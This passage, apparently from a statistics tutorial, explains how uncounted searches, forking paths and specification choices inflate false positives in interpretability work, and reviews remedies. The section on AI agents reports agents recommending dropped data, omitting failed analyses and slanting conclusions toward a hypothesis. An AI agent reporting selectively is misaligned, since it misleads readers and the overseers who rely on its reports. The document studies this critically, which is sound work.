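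Not counting searches greatly raises the false positive rate. If a researcher compares the best result of 60 independent searches with the 5% threshold for a single search, she will find a "significant" neuron in about 95% of models where no neuron has a real effect, since 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

In practice, the searches overlap, so they produce fewer chance results than the same number of independent searches would. Suppose the four metrics are the correlation, the *t*-statistic, the rank correlation and the AUROC. With two groups of prompts, the *t*-statistic depends only on the correlation and ranks the neurons in the same order. The AUROC has the same relationship to the rank correlation, so she has in effect two metrics. For activations that follow a bell curve, the chance values of those two have a correlation of 0.98, so using both produces only about 40% more chance results beyond the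 threshold than using one.

Token positions overlap less. If a neuron's chance scores at any two positions have a correlation of 0.9, three positions are worth about 2.4 independent searches. The five prompt sets have no prompts in common, so they count in full. (Five rewordings of the same 200 remarks would overlap too.)

| Choices tried | Searches run | Independent searches with the same effect | False positive rate at 0.35 | Correct threshold |
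|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 1 | 1 | 5% | 0.35 |
| Three positions | 3 | 2.4 | 12% | 0.36 |
| Three positions, four metrics | 12 | 3.5 | 16% | 0.36 |
| Three positions, four metrics, five prompt sets | 60 | 17 | 59% | 0.38 |

She doesn't need to work out the third column. She can shuffle the labels within each prompt set, rerun all 60 searches and keep the smallest formula p-value from each round. The distribution of those smallest p-values accounts for the overlap between searches, but she has to remember all 60 searches to build it.

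### One analysis can still be a search

In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that the multiple comparisons problem arises even when a researcher runs a single sensible analysis, if she chose it after looking at the data and would have chosen a different one had the data looked different. A p-value depends on what would have happened with other data, so it has to account for the analyses she would have run on them.

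Their example is a study of how Democrats and Republicans do on a short mathematics test framed around either health care or the military. The hypothesis is that the framing matters. An effect only among men would fit the hypothesis, because men might be more ideological, and so would an effect only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. Whichever pattern turns up, the researcher needs only one test to confirm it.

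The same thing can happen with a neuron chosen in advance. Suppose half the sarcasm prompts are about films and half about politics. The researcher plots the neuron's activations, sees a wider gap between sarcastic and sincere prompts for films, and tests only the film prompts. She would have tested the politics prompts if their gap had been wider. If the neuron has nothing to do with sarcasm, her chance of a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, even though she computed only one p-value. Gelman and Loken add that such choices don't feel like choices, because each one looks obvious once the researcher has seen the data.

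They expect some researchers to reply that a paper should simply report what was found. They sympathize with this reply, but point out that it means giving up the p-value, because nobody can then claim that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

Rubin (2017), in *Do p values lose their meaning in exploratory analyses?*, argues that it is usually unclear in exploratory work how many hypotheses a researcher tested and dropped, so the error rate over all of them can't be known. He proposes counting only the tests of the same null hypothesis within a study. On this view, the film prompts and the politics prompts could test separate hypotheses, and neither test would need an adjustment.

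Rubin's rule makes sense for a narrow claim that the researcher would have tested whatever the data looked like. It doesn't apply to the claim that the model has a sarcasm neuron, because any neuron in any of the 60 searches could have supported it, so all those tests bear on one null hypothesis. If she treated every neuron as its own hypothesis, she could report all 6,550 that pass by chance in a single search, each with a valid 5% error rate.

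### Pipelines, preregistration and logs

One remedy is to put the choices in code. If a script picks the topic with the wider gap and then tests it, the script repeats that choice on every shuffle of the labels, and the false positive rate returns to 5%. But if the researcher edits the script after seeing its output on the real labels, the shuffles run the edited version without repeating her decision to edit it.

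Preregistration removes that decision, because the researcher publishes her analysis plan before she collects the data. Gelman and Loken doubt that it would work for most of their own projects, because they formed their best hypotheses while looking at data, often public data that they already knew well. Where new data are easy to get, they recommend an exploratory study followed by a preregistered replication. They cite psychologists who found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgment, then repeated the study with a new sample that should have detected the link more than 99% of the time. The replication gave a p-value of 0.59.

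Interpretability researchers can write new prompts in an afternoon, so they have little excuse for skipping the second study. A registered plan also lets outsiders see when a prediction fails, as happened with Pythia in the layer-matching dispute. But because the model already exists, a researcher can run the whole analysis before she registers it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) concludes that traditional preregistration cannot protect statistical analyses that use language models from p-hacking, and proposes registering for a future model instead. In the sarcasm search, she could then register only the procedure, because neuron 1,207 of layer 17 would be an unrelated neuron in a different network.

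A plan also has to state the choices that matter. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists many that researchers leave undocumented, including the model version, the wording of prompts, the number of samples per condition, how to handle refusals, and how to average over runs. Most of these choices arise whenever a language model writes or labels the prompts.

A log of every run of the search script is easier to keep than a plan, and it gives a count to use in a Bonferroni correction. But the log omits the plots the researcher glanced at and the analyses she would have run on other data, so its count is a minimum.

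### Specification curves

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, suggest reporting every reasonable analysis instead of defending one. They call one complete set of analysis choices a specification. The researcher lists all the specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another. She then estimates them all, plots the results in order of size and tests them jointly.

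Simonsohn and colleagues applied this to a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Critics had objected to how the study handled outliers and damages. Simonsohn and colleagues combined five kinds of choice, such as which storms to exclude and which regression to use, into 1,728 specifications. Only 37 gave a significant result, all in the predicted direction.

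Specifications that share data give similar results, so we can't use a formula to calculate how many of the 1,728 should be significant by chance. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and re-estimated all 1,728 specifications each time. In 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, at least 37 were significant, so the p-value was 0.85. The same method supported the finding of a well-known field experiment that employers called back fewer applicants with distinctively Black names. In that case, 85 of 90 specifications were significant, and no shuffled dataset had as many.

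This is the same permutation test as before with a different summary. The neuron search uses the maximum, while Simonsohn and colleagues use the median effect, the share of estimates with the dominant sign, or the share that have that sign and are significant. Their summaries suit a claim that a finding doesn't depend on arbitrary choices, but they can miss an effect that exists under only a few of those choices. If sarcasm is readable only at the last token, two-thirds of the 60 searches will find nothing, and the median will look like chance while the maximum stands out.

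Choosing the list of specifications still takes judgement. Simonsohn and colleagues admit that experts will draw up different lists and that nobody thinks of every option in one sitting, but they argue that a selectively chosen family of analyses is harder to hide than a single selectively chosen analysis. They also suggest preregistering the whole list. *Inference with specification curve analysis* reports that the developers of a software package for these analyses held back from adding the joint test because it was unclear when the test is appropriate.

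### Searches by AI agents

The time each comparison took used to limit how many an analyst tried. AI agents, which are language models that write and run their own code, remove most of that limit. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse online experiments. In several sessions, the agent recommended dropping data from unfavourable days, and some users asked it for any seven-day period with a significant result. The team now audits finished sessions for searches across metrics or time windows.

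Other developers put the rule in the agent's instructions. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes a dataset, picks a question, runs the analyses and writes the paper. The developers tested it on 36 datasets, from seismograms to chest X-rays, and it ran code about 32 times per study. They prompt the agent to "COUNT every test you actually ran and correct for THAT count", but also to set aside any failed or weak analysis, including a failed test of the main hypothesis, and leave it out of the paper. The agent set aside 67 of 332 analyses across the 36 studies.

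The two instructions are arithmetically compatible, because the correction must cover the analyses the agent set aside. But the reader sees a corrected p-value without the tests it was corrected for, and she may be unable to tell whether the headline result was the original hypothesis or the strongest of several fallbacks.

A separate program checks the agent's output and sends it back if it breaks a rule. Li and colleagues report only one rejection for a missing or understated number of tests. They report 51 rejections, in 26 of the 36 studies, for leaving a non-significant analysis in the paper, and interpret these as attempts to present weak results as findings. Some may not have been, since the rule as they describe it removes every non-significant analysis except the headline one, even if the agent honestly labelled it as a failure. The single rejection for miscounting is weak evidence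 that the agent counted honestly, because the listed conditions check its stated number against the analyses it chose to list. Comparing the stated numbers with the saved logs of each run would be a better test.

Experiments on whether agents find effects that aren't there give mixed results. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) asked four agents to build a model that forecasts financial returns and to judge whether it would beat the historical average. When the returns were unpredictable, all four gave more false positives than a conventional test. Adding one sentence that specified a 5% significance level reduced false positives for the three commercial agents, but they also detected fewer real effects.

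*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told two agents to choose, among defensible analyses, the result closest to a hypothesis. The share of significant estimates in the hypothesised direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, both within the margin of error. The instruction changed the agents' conclusions more than their estimates. In one run, the agent described an estimate with a p-value of 0.10 as "the largest negative point estimate". One agent also accepted either of two tests as support in 5 of 20 runs instead of 1, though chance could easily produce a difference that small.

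Reading the final paper is not a reliable way to detect an uncounted search. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different assigned personas explored different analyses of the data, and many of their selective reports passed a methodological review. The reviewers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) instead read the raw model calls and all the code. They found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in two case studies, and the agents dropped marketable early claims in favour of negative results. Seven of the 11 people who gave a prediction had expected cherry-picking, but two cases can't establish how agents usually behave.

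A researcher can rerun an agent from scratch, which she can't do with a person. She can give it shuffled labels 99 times and count how often it reports a sarcasm neuron. The resulting null distribution reflects all of the agent's undocumented choices, including the data-dependent ones that worry Gelman and Loken. Li and colleagues report a cost of $2.63 and 29 minutes per paper with Claude Sonnet 5, so 99 runs would cost about $260. She would have to withhold the prompt text, because an agent that read it would notice that half the sarcastic remarks were mislabeled.

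### What the report should contain

For the sarcasm search, the entries might be as follows. The results are invented, but they fit the thresholds calculated above.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 131,072 neurons (32 layers of 4,096), with correlations of either sign |
| Choices tried | Five prompt sets, four metrics and three token positions, which make 60 searches. An earlier attempt with politeness labels is not part of the null. |
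| Null | Shuffle the labels within each prompt set, use the same shuffle for all neurons, metrics and positions, rerun all 60 searches, and keep the smallest formula p-value |
| Number of shuffles | 9,999, fixed in advance |
| Winner | Neuron 1,207 of layer 17, with a correlation of 0.42 at the last token in the third prompt set |
| Corrected p-value | 13 shuffles did at least as well, so *p* = 14/10,000 = 0.0014 |
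| Held-out effect | Correlation of 0.31 on 200 new prompts (95% interval 0.18 to 0.43) |
| Runners-up | Neurons in layers 15, 17 and 18 also passed, at 0.41, 0.40 and 0.39, so the data do not single out layer 17 |
| Other settings | The winner's correlation at the last token was between 0.24 and 0.36 in the other four prompt sets |

For a fitted direction, the first row would give the number of dimensions and the fitting method, and the direction would be refitted in every shuffle used to build the null. If the researcher can't reconstruct everything she tried, she should write that in the second row. The corrected p-value is then too small by an unknown amount, and her claim rests on the held-out correlation, provided she wrote the new prompts after choosing the neuron.
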